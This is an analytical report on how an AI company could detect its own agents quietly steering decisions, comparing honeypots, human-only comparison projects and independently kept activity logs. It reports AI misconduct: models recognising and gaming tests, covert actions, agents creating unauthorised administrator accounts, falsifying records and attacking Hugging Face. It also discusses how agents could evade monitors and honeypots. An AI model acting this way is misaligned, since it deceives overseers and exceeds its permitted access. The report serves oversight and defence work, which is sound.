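Nobody knows the true value of r for any model, and the available measurements capture different things. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognizing an evaluation, verbalizing that recognition in the chain of thought, and acting on it. A model can do one without the others. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Nayan and colleagues found that recognition, acting on it and controlling it vary independently.

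In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, reported the results of training two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a written rule against scheming before they acted. Across a range of tests, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. OpenAI cautioned that the models' growing ability to recognize tests might have distorted the result.

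The caution was reasonable. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 OpenAI post by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, examined an earlier stretch of o3's training that aimed only at capability. During that stretch, the share of alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as intended) in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although nobody had trained it on tests of that kind. Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) reported that removing awareness of being tested increased covert behavior and that injecting this awareness reduced it.

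Later findings on whether awareness changes behavior are mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing verbalized awareness made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to misbehave in some honeypots. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues on open-weight models, in which inserting or removing statements of awareness had at most small effects on the answers. The experiments used different models and tasks, so their results need not conflict. If recognition changes behavior only some of the time, r in the formula should count only those times.

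In 2026, evaluation awareness became a standard topic in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Anthropic measured less verbalized awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 than in its predecessor, but warned that the model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. In Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found significantly more verbalized awareness than in earlier models, and internal representations that largely distinguished tests from real use, but had so far seen only modest effects on behavior. In its card for Mythos 5, Anthropic described the rates of evaluation awareness as significant and the awareness as "not always verbalized".

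In the newest measurements, from the 100 AISI scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of the misconduct in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. This seems to fit Anthropic's description of Opus 5 as its "most aligned model to date" on an automated audit. But the later Anthropic models also suspected they were in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in 2% of runs and identified the purpose in 45% when the researchers asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, because greater awareness of being tested could also explain it.

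Suspicion can distort a result in the other direction, as with GPT-6 Astra, which wrote in 89% of its runs that its tools' outputs were fabricated. A model that thinks nothing is real may do things it would avoid if it believed the situation was real, so some of the 32% could be false alarms. The AISI team still counts the behavior as important evidence, partly because some models have also claimed to be in a simulation during real use. In the July incident, Mythos 5 dismissed the real people it was acting against as simulated.

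### What verbalized awareness measures

Most system cards report how often a model writes that it may be in a test. This rate is a minimum for how often the model recognizes tests, because it can recognize one without mentioning it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) notes that models which don't write out their reasoning verbalize awareness less than 1% of the time, but don't obviously behave as though they were unaware. The rate also depends on the setting. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), which studied how models respond to hints about a user's preferences, the rate stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. In OpenAI's tests for scheming, it reached 26.8% for GPT-5.2.

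A falling rate of misconduct is especially hard to interpret. In one test, Schoen and Nitishinskaya put o3 under pressure to falsify a log. Between the end of capability training and the model's release, misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7% of runs, and reasoning about oversight or rewards fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well or to leave that reasoning out, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still looking for a way to tell which.

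Asking a model directly whether a transcript comes from a test gives something closer to a maximum for its ability to spot tests, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot it unprompted. Li and colleagues asked 12 models about 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real transcript. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest. The method relies on models answering honestly, which nobody has verified. It is also sensitive to details such as which model produced the real transcripts.

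Researchers with access to a model's internals can check whether it recognizes a test without asking it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of six models, and it separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six. This shows that the models' activations contain information that distinguishes tests from real use, but not whether the models use that information.

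The minimum and maximum can be far apart. For GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's scheming tests, they were 26.8% and 99.99%. With q = 0.05, the formula gives 81 honeypots for the first figure and about 600,000 for the second. A company that reports only the verbalized rate is reporting the minimum, which gives the lowest estimate of how many honeypots it needs. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, at least one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

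### Slow steering and borrowed graders

Honeypots are good at detecting misconduct that an agent either commits or doesn't, such as granting itself access it doesn't need or leaving a bad result out of a report. They are much less useful for detecting slow steering. No single staged case could reveal the 55% tilt in the compute-triage example, because no answer to that one case would be wrong.

Staff could stage many contested cases and count how often the agents favor each side. They would need roughly 620 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a tilt of five percentage points, with a 5% false-alarm rate. But if the agents recognized nine in ten cases as tests and split those evenly, the tilt across all the cases would shrink to half a point. Staff would then need about 62,000 cases, because a tilt one-tenth the size takes a hundred times as many to detect. For a discrete temptation, the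 same recognition rate would only multiply the number of honeypots needed by ten. With a bias this small, it would be much easier to count the agents' real decisions.

Honeypots also take labor, and at an AI company the obvious source of labor is the agents. AISI ran its sabotage scenarios with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four models it was testing. In the later study, Opus 5 ran the scenarios and was again among the models tested. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* similarly criticizes Anthropic for using evaluator models largely from the same family as the models they evaluate, because agreement between them may reflect shared assumptions. An agent that is steering the company could make honeypots easy to recognize if it helps write them, or excuse failures if it grades them.

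In one small real example, Sonnet 4.5 refused to help Souly and colleagues format the descriptions of their scenarios, citing discomfort with research that involved deception. An open refusal is harmless, because the researchers can do the formatting themselves. It would be much harder to notice if a model agreed and then did the job slightly badly.

Checking the flagged transcripts, as AISI's reviewers did, finds false alarms but not misses. To find misses, people would have to read a random sample of the transcripts that the grader passed. They could also write a few transcripts containing known misconduct and see whether the grader catches them. Souly and colleagues also mention that it's hard to tune a grader for sabotage without confirmed examples, and the written transcripts would help with that.

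### Ways to make honeypots harder to recognize

Building tests from realistic data is the best-supported way to keep agents from recognizing them. Rebuilding tests from real transcripts reduced GPT-5.2's suspicion to its level in ordinary use, and in forum comments the evaluation researcher Ivanov describes making his own tests for scheming indistinguishable from production data. These results hold for particular models acting as judges, and a more capable model might still see a difference. High-stakes tasks may also become less suspicious without any change to the tests, because, as Souly and colleagues point out, such a task is no longer evidence of a test if agents handle equally sensitive work in real use. This is closer to being true at an AI company whose agents already run safety experiments every day than at an outside institute.

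Honeypots depend on agents not knowing their design. The agents in the July attack on Hugging Face planned around an automated check because they had read a paper describing it. At a company where agents write most of the code and search the internal documents, they could easily find a honeypot design stored in the usual places. A design also becomes less useful each time it catches an agent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya note that developers turn misbehavior they catch into new evaluations and then improve their models against them, which may favor models that are better at guessing when someone is watching. The company could keep some designs out of training altogether, but a known fault would then go uncorrected for longer. Keeping the designs inside the company would also prevent outsiders from judging whether they are any good.

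Having people write the honeypots keeps the agents under test from shaping them, but does little to make the tests convincing. GPT-5.2 recognized traditional evaluations, many of them handcrafted, almost every time. Writing by hand is also slow. At half a working day each, 598 honeypots would take one person well over a year. It would be sensible for people to choose the temptation, write the rule for failure and grade a sample, and for a model from another developer to fill in the routine detail.

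Honeypots might still deter misbehavior. If agents can't tell them from real work, perhaps they will behave well everywhere. Ivanov regards suspicion during real use as an acceptable by-product of good tests. At present there seems to be little of it, since GPT-5.2 wrote that it might be in an alignment test in only 0.018% of real conversations. A company could raise that figure by announcing that it plants honeypots. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that if good behavior depends on a belief about monitoring, it will last only where the model holds that belief, and an agent might reasonably conclude that some of the company's systems are unwatched. Honeypots also deter only acts that an agent expects them to catch. An agent that favors one side in 55 close calls out of 100 is unlikely to be caught by a honeypot, so it has little reason to stop even if it suspects that every task is one.

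## Projects run only by humans as a comparison

A human-only canary project avoids the main weakness of honeypots because it uses real work. If people choose which task to repeat only after the agents have finished it, the agents have no test to recognize. A company could also estimate the fair share of contested computing slots for capability projects by having people decide some of the cases. The compute-triage example used an assumed figure for this share.

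But the people who do the work need tools, data and skills that the agents have not already shaped.

### Three forms of comparison

People can redo a sample of the agents' work from the raw inputs. In the earlier case of the slanted weekly report, two researchers would write their own summary from the original results of every run, without seeing the agents' version. One difference between the versions would be weak evidence, because competent analysts often disagree about what matters in the same data, and either version could contain a mistake. Steering becomes a better explanation if the differences lean the same way over many repeats, for instance if the agents keep leaving out bad results from the same group of projects. To learn how much disagreement is normal, the company can have two people separately redo some of the same tasks.

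If agents slant one report in 20 and the people who repeat the work always notice, repeating the work behind 59 randomly chosen reports gives a 95% chance of finding at least one slanted report. The same number of honeypots is needed when agents never recognize them.

Alternatively, the company can reserve a function for humans, such as briefing the board. An agent can still draft the same briefing separately, and a board member can then list what appears in only one version. If the agents' versions repeatedly leave out important facts, that would suggest steering. But the human briefers may have learned those facts in conversations the agents had no access to, and they have interests of their own. A manager might dwell on a rival's delays and skip over her own. A board that meets monthly also gets only 12 pairs of briefings a year. That may be enough to reveal a grave omission, but it is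 far too few to reveal a slight slant.

The most rigorous comparison assigns tasks at random to humans or agents. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, used a similar design at METR to measure how AI affected the speed of 16 programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, before a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one, so they could not choose tasks to suit the tool. Screen recordings let the researchers check that the programmers had followed the rules. To look for steering, a company would compare agents with people working without AI, and record which options each group chose.

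Randomization makes the two sets of tasks alike on average, so a large difference in the choices probably comes from who made them. The comparison doesn't show why they chose differently. Agents may know the computing cluster better, people may be more cautious, and a reviewer from a safety team may favor safety projects. If people gave capability projects 45% of the contested slots and agents gave them 55%, the leaders would still have to say which share they wanted, if either.

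No AI developer has publicly described using any of these forms to check its agents for steering. The nearest examples have other purposes. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of a rollout at Microsoft, cites field experiments that gave AI to randomly chosen developers and measured their output. Some found a significant increase in the number of accepted code changes, while others found no significant change. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and held 53 interviews to learn how AI was changing their work. Mann's *Internal Docs Show Meta Putting Limits on Claude and Codex, Fearing Distillation* reports that Meta restricts one engineering division's use of outside coding agents out of concern about distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. A developer could be running a canary project in secret, and would have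 some reason to keep it secret, since its agents can read internal documents.

### How large a tilt a small team could detect

Suppose that the company in the compute-triage example assigns some contested cases to people at random, and that they choose the capability project in 50% of them, against the agents' 55%. The number of cases that each side has to decide before the difference is likely to show is

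n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true shares. The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For shares of 55% and 50%, n is about 1,560, and for 70% and 50% it is about 90.

| Agents' share (people: 50%) | Cases for each side | Hours of human work | Working days for three people |
|---|---|---|---|
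| 55% | 1,560 | 3,120 | 130 |
| 60% | 380 | 770 | 32 |
| 65% | 170 | 330 | 14 |
| 70% | 90 | 180 | 8 |

The hours are calculated as if each case takes as long as the average task in Becker and colleagues' trial. At the trial's rate of $150 an hour, the human side of the comparison would cost about $468,000 for the smallest tilt in the table and $27,000 for the largest.

A team of three could therefore detect a tilt of about 12 percentage points in a month, or seven in a quarter. The five-point tilt in the example would take them half a year. If the company trains a new model every few weeks, as Cotra describes, the result would be an average over several models, which could hide a tilt in just one of them. With simpler cases that take half an hour each, the same team would need about 33 working days to detect the five-point tilt.

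The figure of 1,560 is much higher than the 620 staged cases in the honeypot calculation. That calculation treated 50% as the known fair share and looked for a tilt in one direction only. Here the company also has to estimate the human share, and it tests for a difference in either direction.

Agents can decide far more cases than people can, so the company could make the agents' side of the comparison much larger. People would still have to decide at least 780 or so cases. The company could lower that number by having people decide the same cases as the agents, without seeing the agents' choices. If the two sides agreed on 85% of cases, about 470 would be enough. But contested cases are chosen because reasonable people disagree on them, so agreement could be lower. If people and agents agreed only half the time, using the same cases would not reduce the number needed.

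Regular testing also adds false alarms. A company that ran a fresh comparison every month would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if its agents were perfectly fair. The company could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but it would then need more cases.

### Contamination

Human teams use compilers, software libraries, search tools and datasets, and agents may have written or filtered any of these. This contamination tends to make the human results resemble the agents' results, so it mainly causes the comparison to miss steering. For example, if agents removed some inconvenient records from a dataset months ago, people who analyze it honestly and by hand will reach the same conclusion as the agents. "Raw inputs" therefore has to mean the data as they were before any agent handled them.

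AI is hard to exclude even from a careful experiment. Becker and colleagues banned generative AI tools from half of the tasks but still allowed search engines, which sometimes use AI internally. Software written outside the company isn't reliably free of AI either. In February 2026, METR (2026) estimated that about 4% of code changes on GitHub, the main platform for open-source software, came from Claude Code.

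Computer scientists have studied one version of this problem for decades. A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into the machine code that a computer runs. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson described a compiler that inserts a hidden flaw into certain programs. It also recognizes its own source code and puts the alteration into each new version of itself that it compiles. The source code can then be clean while every compiler built from it is compromised. Thompson concluded, in a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015), that no amount of checking source code protects people from code they cannot trust.

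A human team that reads every line of its own code but compiles it with the company's tools is in a similar position, and reading the code more carefully would not help.

### Checking one compiler with another

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes a way to check whether a compiler matches its source code. It requires the suspect compiler's source code and a second compiler with a different origin. An engineer compiles this source code with the second compiler. The resulting compiler should behave as the source code prescribes, although its machine code will differ from the suspect's because a different compiler produced it. The engineer then uses this new compiler to compile the same source code again.

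If the suspect compiler is clean, the final result should match it bit for bit, because both came from the same source code and the compilers that produced them should behave identically. An alteration hidden only in the suspect's machine code would cause a mismatch.

The test assumes that engineers originally built the suspect compiler from that same source code, with the same settings, and that it produces the same output every time it gets the same input. The second compiler must translate the suspect compiler's source code correctly, but it may have flaws, even malicious ones, that don't affect this job. The computer that runs the test must not alter the results. A match shows only that the machine code corresponds to the source code, so somebody still has to read the source code in case the flaw is written there openly.

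For a human-only project, the hardest requirement to meet is that the two compilers have different origins. The same family of agents may have worked on both, even if the compilers come from rival companies. An archived compiler from before either company used agents would be a better choice, if it can still compile the current source code.

Wheeler's method is so precise because a compiler has one correct output for a given input and settings. But two honest research teams will not write the same report bit for bit, and a search tool has no single correct way to rank its results. A human team can apply the weaker version of the idea by repeating part of an analysis with an older library or an independently collected dataset and seeing whether the conclusion changes. A change would need an explanation, but it could just mean the older library was worse.

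### Developers who prefer not to work without AI

A comparison also needs people willing to work without AI, and METR's two attempts show how quickly they have become hard to recruit. In the 2025 trial, tasks took 19% longer when programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

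The models in that trial are long outdated, so its slowdown is a poor guide to current agents. The trial is more relevant here because experienced people misjudged a tool's effect on their own work by almost 40 percentage points. Staff at an AI company could be equally wrong if they say that agents haven't changed what their team works on, which is a reason to measure the difference and not just ask about it.

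METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. It collected data on more than 800 tasks, but in February 2026 it called the results an unreliable signal. It estimated that AI cut the returning programmers' time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase, and the new recruits' time by 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

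METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because the people and tasks that AI helped most were missing. More programmers than before declined to take part, since they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Another reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably contributed.

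METR had trouble repeating the study because the developers who stayed, and the tasks they submitted, were no longer typical. The Next Web's *Developers won’t work without AI anymore* reports that METR could not do so because developers refused to participate, which is an overstatement, since dozens of them did.

These gaps would be even more of a problem in a search for steering. The tasks that people least want to do by hand are likely to be the ones the company has handed over to agents most completely, which gives agents the most room to steer. Unlike METR, an AI company can order its staff to take part. It can also fix the list of tasks itself, but it would still have to check compliance, because an engineer facing 20 hours of work would be strongly tempted to ask an agent for help.

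Finding suitable staff may be harder than ordering them to take part. Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, who said that he had submitted 22 code changes one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. A pseudonymous OpenAI researcher also said that he no longer wrote any code. Both are prominent enthusiasts and may not be typical of their colleagues. But a company that wanted experienced people to rebuild an experiment by hand would be asking some of them to start writing code themselves again.

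### Whether people keep the skill

The best-known evidence that people lose skills when they use AI comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. In late 2021, the centers introduced a tool that highlights suspicious growths during an examination of the colon, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction with those from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

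The study was observational, and the patients examined later were slightly younger and more often male than those examined earlier. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists further objections. The study did not report how long doctors spent looking. Neither the average number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced ones fell significantly, although a real loss of skill should probably have affected both.

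A newer trial found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of five millimeters or more. Among the six experienced doctors, that share was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after it. From these counts alone, the plausible range runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about three, so a drop as large as the Polish one is unlikely, at least on this measure. The seven less experienced doctors showed no significant change either, though some of them did very few examinations in the last phase. (The researchers had planned for 1,376 examinations per phase to detect a five-point change, almost exactly what the formula above gives for 30%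 against 35%.)

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss may be temporary. If so, a company should take people off agents for months at a time instead of switching them from task to task, because an engineer who alternates is still using AI, like the Polish doctors. But METR points out that assigning whole people instead of single tasks makes effects harder to detect and AI's keenest users more likely to decline.

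Laboratory experiments give clearer evidence of cause and effect, but over much shorter periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), randomly chosen participants had an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems, then lost it without warning. On the last three problems, they solved 57%, against 74% for those who had worked alone from the start. That gap was probably inflated, because weak participants were less likely to be excluded if they could get answers from the AI. In a second experiment, which tested everyone's ability beforehand, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The decline was concentrated among participants who said they had mainly asked for answers. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, but participants chose how to use the AI, so their way of using it may not have caused the difference.

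*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar result for logic puzzles. Participants asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked for help did worse once it was no longer available.

Anthropic ran a trial that is closer to the work of an AI company. Engineers had 35 minutes to complete a coding task with a software library called Trio, then took a quiz. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that the 52 participants averaged 50% if they had used AI and 67% if they had not, and that AI users did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors. The trial measured how well people learned something new, so it does not show that they forgot anything. But people who repeat an agent's work need to be able to tell why a result is wrong. The same article describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on a non-AI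 automated system for more than ten years. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

None of this shows that AI researchers are losing the skills they would need. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies of physicians, concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

Skill loss would also affect the three forms unequally. Someone who has become a worse judge of contested cases will make more mistakes, but these needn't favor capability projects over safety projects, so the count can still work. Skill loss is a bigger problem when repeating an experiment. If an agent reports that an idea failed and an out-of-practice team gets it to work, that is still evidence against the report. But if the team fails too, its own mistakes may be the reason, and the company could wrongly take the failure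 as confirmation of the agent's report.

### Cost, speed and the choice of human projects

Even if each of the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform were no faster than a person, a human team of ten could repeat only about one part in 3,000 of their work. That can still be enough to detect a consistent tilt, because the number of cases needed depends on the size of the tilt and hardly at all on the total number of decisions. A sample of 1,560 cases is about as informative for a million decisions as for 100,000. Repeating such a small fraction is a problem when misconduct is rare and concentrated. If agents slanted only the one report that decided next year's budget, a random sample would almost certainly miss it, so the company would do better to have people repeat its most important decisions every time.

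The length of the tasks is a bigger problem. The table assumed two hours each, but if agents come to handle projects that would take a person two weeks, 90 repeats would take 7,200 hours, or 300 working days for a team of three. A company could then do only enough repeats to detect very large effects, and it would get the answer long after it had acted on the agents' results. People could instead repeat one critical step of each project, such as the selection of data, but they would have to know which step mattered.

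As the speed gap widens, human-only projects and those that use agents also become less alike. A human team that can run three experiments a month will choose them differently from agents that can run 300. Some differences in direction would then come from the pace of the work rather than from steering.

Agents may also influence which projects remain run only by humans. They might prepare the cost estimates, and could accurately report that the human team costs ten times as much per result. Executives would then have a sound commercial reason to close the project or confine it to minor work. Work that people still do without AI by default can't replace such a project as a comparison. At Anthropic, that work makes up less than a tenth of AI research and development, and it is probably what AI does worst or what nobody has yet handed over, so it would be a different kind of task from the agents'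 work.

To protect the project, a board could fix its budget and rules several years in advance, so that closing it requires a public board vote rather than a routine cost cut. People outside the teams concerned could choose the sample at random after the agents have finished the work. They would need a complete list of that work, and if agents compile the list, the agents can influence the sample even though the selection is random.

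## Keeping activity logs on infrastructure the agents do not run

At most companies, a complete list of the agents' work would have to come from activity logs, the automatic records of which program did what and when. Logs also let investigators review events that nobody found suspicious at the time. How much they can trust an entry depends on who could have changed it before they read it.

### From an action to a reader

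Suppose an agent at the fictional company in the compute-triage example starts a job on eight GPUs, the chips that run AI models. If the agent's own program logs the job, the agent can leave out the entry or describe a different job. It is better for the scheduler, which assigns the GPUs, to log the job, because no authorized job can start without the scheduler. The engineers who maintain the logging code must not depend on agents to write or approve changes to it.

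The entry then has to travel to storage somewhere else. The people who run that connection need to be able to keep it open without the agents' cooperation. Otherwise agents could interrupt it, and an hour of missing entries would look like an hour in which nothing happened. (If the scheduler numbers its entries, the recipient can at least see that some are missing.)

An independent custodian, such as a separate security team or an outside firm, needs to run the log storage through administrator accounts that the agents can neither use nor create. Agents that gain access to those accounts can delete or rewrite evidence. Append-only storage accepts new entries but rejects changes to old ones. In a hash chain, each entry includes a short code calculated from the previous entry, so changing an old entry creates a mismatch with the code stored in the next one.

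A person who answers to the board should also decide how long to keep the entries. An agent told to cut storage costs could recommend deleting old logs for a sound commercial reason, and the evidence would be gone before anyone looked for it.

An investigator who needs a log entry months later should be able to search the whole store herself, because an agent that runs the search for her also chooses what she sees. She then has to work out what the entry means. An accurate entry can show that an account used eight GPUs for six hours without showing whether anyone wanted the job done. If she asks a model from the same family as the agents to explain the entry, that model may supply an innocent explanation for a steering agent's activity.

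### The agent's account and the outside record

Status reports, code comments and experiment summaries are an agent's own account of its actions, while scheduler entries and cloud providers' invoices are recorded outside the agent. A transcript contains both. The agent writes the chain of thought and the final message, and the software around it normally records its commands and their results.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a case in which an agent's account of its action differed from the action itself. During the July attack on Hugging Face, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a change to the company's private code and attached an inaccurate, harmless-sounding description. An AI analyst that later summarized the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The proposed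 change was better evidence than the description or the summary, because someone who read only one of those would have missed the deception.

The agent's own words are still worth keeping, because an outside record can show that a command ran but seldom shows why. The July agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but showed no interest in altering their chains of thought, although a reader with the full transcript would see both. Wijk and colleagues could therefore read quite explicit statements of what the agents were trying to do. They don't know why the agents left their reasoning alone, so other models can't be counted on to do the same.

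### Comparing logs with separate meters

A log kept by an honest custodian can still be incomplete. One way to check is to compare it with a measurement that someone else makes for another purpose.

| Meter | Who holds it | Mismatch worth investigating | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud bill | The cloud provider | The provider charges for more machine time than authorized jobs used | Misuse inside an authorized job |
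| Power use | The data center operator or utility | Machines that the log lists as idle draw heavy power | A small group of agents, or work that replaces other work on a busy machine |
| Network traffic | The network team or carrier | Machines contact destinations that no task requires | Traffic that passes through a permitted service |
| Access grants | The team that runs the identity system | An account has rights that no person approved | Misuse of rights that somebody did approve |

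These meters are independent of the agents only to the extent that the people who hold them are. A company that owns its data centers gets no outside bill for machine time, and if agents administer the identity system, they also control its list of accounts.

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 suggests that access grants are the easiest place to start. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 26 June agents created two administrator accounts on an internal service that supplied software packages. Responders discovered unauthorized administrator access on 5 July, after the agents' traffic had overloaded the service and taken it down. If someone had compared the list of administrators with human approvals every day, they could have found the accounts within about a day instead of nine, provided they obtained the list by a route that the new administrators couldn't alter. When responders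 returned to the problem on 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

### A gap in the computing bill

Suppose the fictional company rents 1,000 GPUs. Its cloud provider bills it for 720,000 GPU-hours over a 30-day month (1,000 × 24 × 30). An accountant adds up the jobs that people authorized, then subtracts the known overheads.

| Item | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Billed by the cloud provider | 720,000 |
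| Authorized jobs | 662,000 |
| Reserved but idle | 31,000 |
| Crashed jobs and restarts | 12,000 |
| Maintenance | 6,000 |
| Unexplained | 9,000 |

The unexplained hours are 1.25% of the bill, the equivalent of 12.5 GPUs running all month. A rogue deployment might have used them, or the provider might have rounded up part-used hours. In earlier months, the unexplained amount averaged 5,000 GPU-hours, with a standard deviation of 2,000. This month's total is two standard deviations above that average. A total at least that high would occur by chance in about one month in 44 if the variation follows a bell curve.

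The accountant then splits the gap by day and by machine. A gap that jumps whenever large jobs crash is probably a bookkeeping problem. If the same dozen GPUs are busy every night with no authorized job, someone should check what they are running. The usual 5,000 hours also need an explanation, because that average would include usage by any hidden agents that were already there when the company started comparing.

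With this much ordinary variation, a deployment that uses fewer than about six GPUs would seldom stand out. There would also be no gap if agents requested 100 GPUs for an authorized job that needs 90 and used the other ten for themselves. The list of authorized jobs also has to come from human approvals, because agents that can add entries to it can close the gap by authorizing their own work.

### The Hugging Face attack in the records

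In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents later involved in the attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate each from the others. Many had tasks that probably had no legitimate solution. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

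While looking for ways to cheat, agents found they could leave messages for one another on the shared package service. From 8 to 13 July, about 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They used credentials that people had exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run code on its production systems, and they downloaded four private code repositories before the company shut them out on 13 July.

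In every case that Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that reasoned about falsifying transcripts wanted to fool the automated scorer mentioned earlier, not human investigators. Most of the agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour hoped to learn how it worked. OpenAI had never implemented the transcript check that they feared.

OpenAI had recorded signs of trouble well before July. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a network alert led responders to an evaluation whose agents were using the package service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. After the outage of early July, OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, fixed the flaws it had found and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. It says that the leaders responsible for incident response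 did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The June alert was one it failed to act on, because people had read the right record but underestimated it.

Hugging Face's own monitoring detected the attack first. When the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew in some detail what the attacker had done but not which model was behind the attack. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

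On 19 July, unusual activity in OpenAI's identity system set off another alert. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Its records also contained the address of OpenAI's package service and an outside storage account that OpenAI had just traced to its agents. By comparing records, Hugging Face learned who had taken the actions in its logs, and OpenAI learned whom its agents had attacked. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later reconstruction in which Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from logs on a machine they had used and matched them to its own platform's logs.

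### What the investigators could not see

Wijk and colleagues, invited in by OpenAI, worked from a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search is more likely to find agents that did what the investigators already expected. OpenAI later added an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, which it chose with a simple search for agents that had used the board.

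Wijk and colleagues checked the two records against each other by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of it, because most were missing a small part of the agent's run. The test was sensible, but even if they had traced all 100 messages to agents in the set, the sample would have been too small to rule out that agents outside it had posted 3% of the 63,000 messages that were not files, or about 1,900.

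Some of the gaps had ordinary causes. The agents' working environments sometimes restarted and lost recent activity, and some transcripts ended early. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times. Agents exchanged a small share of their messages on other parts of the package service and on outside services. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at once, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why.

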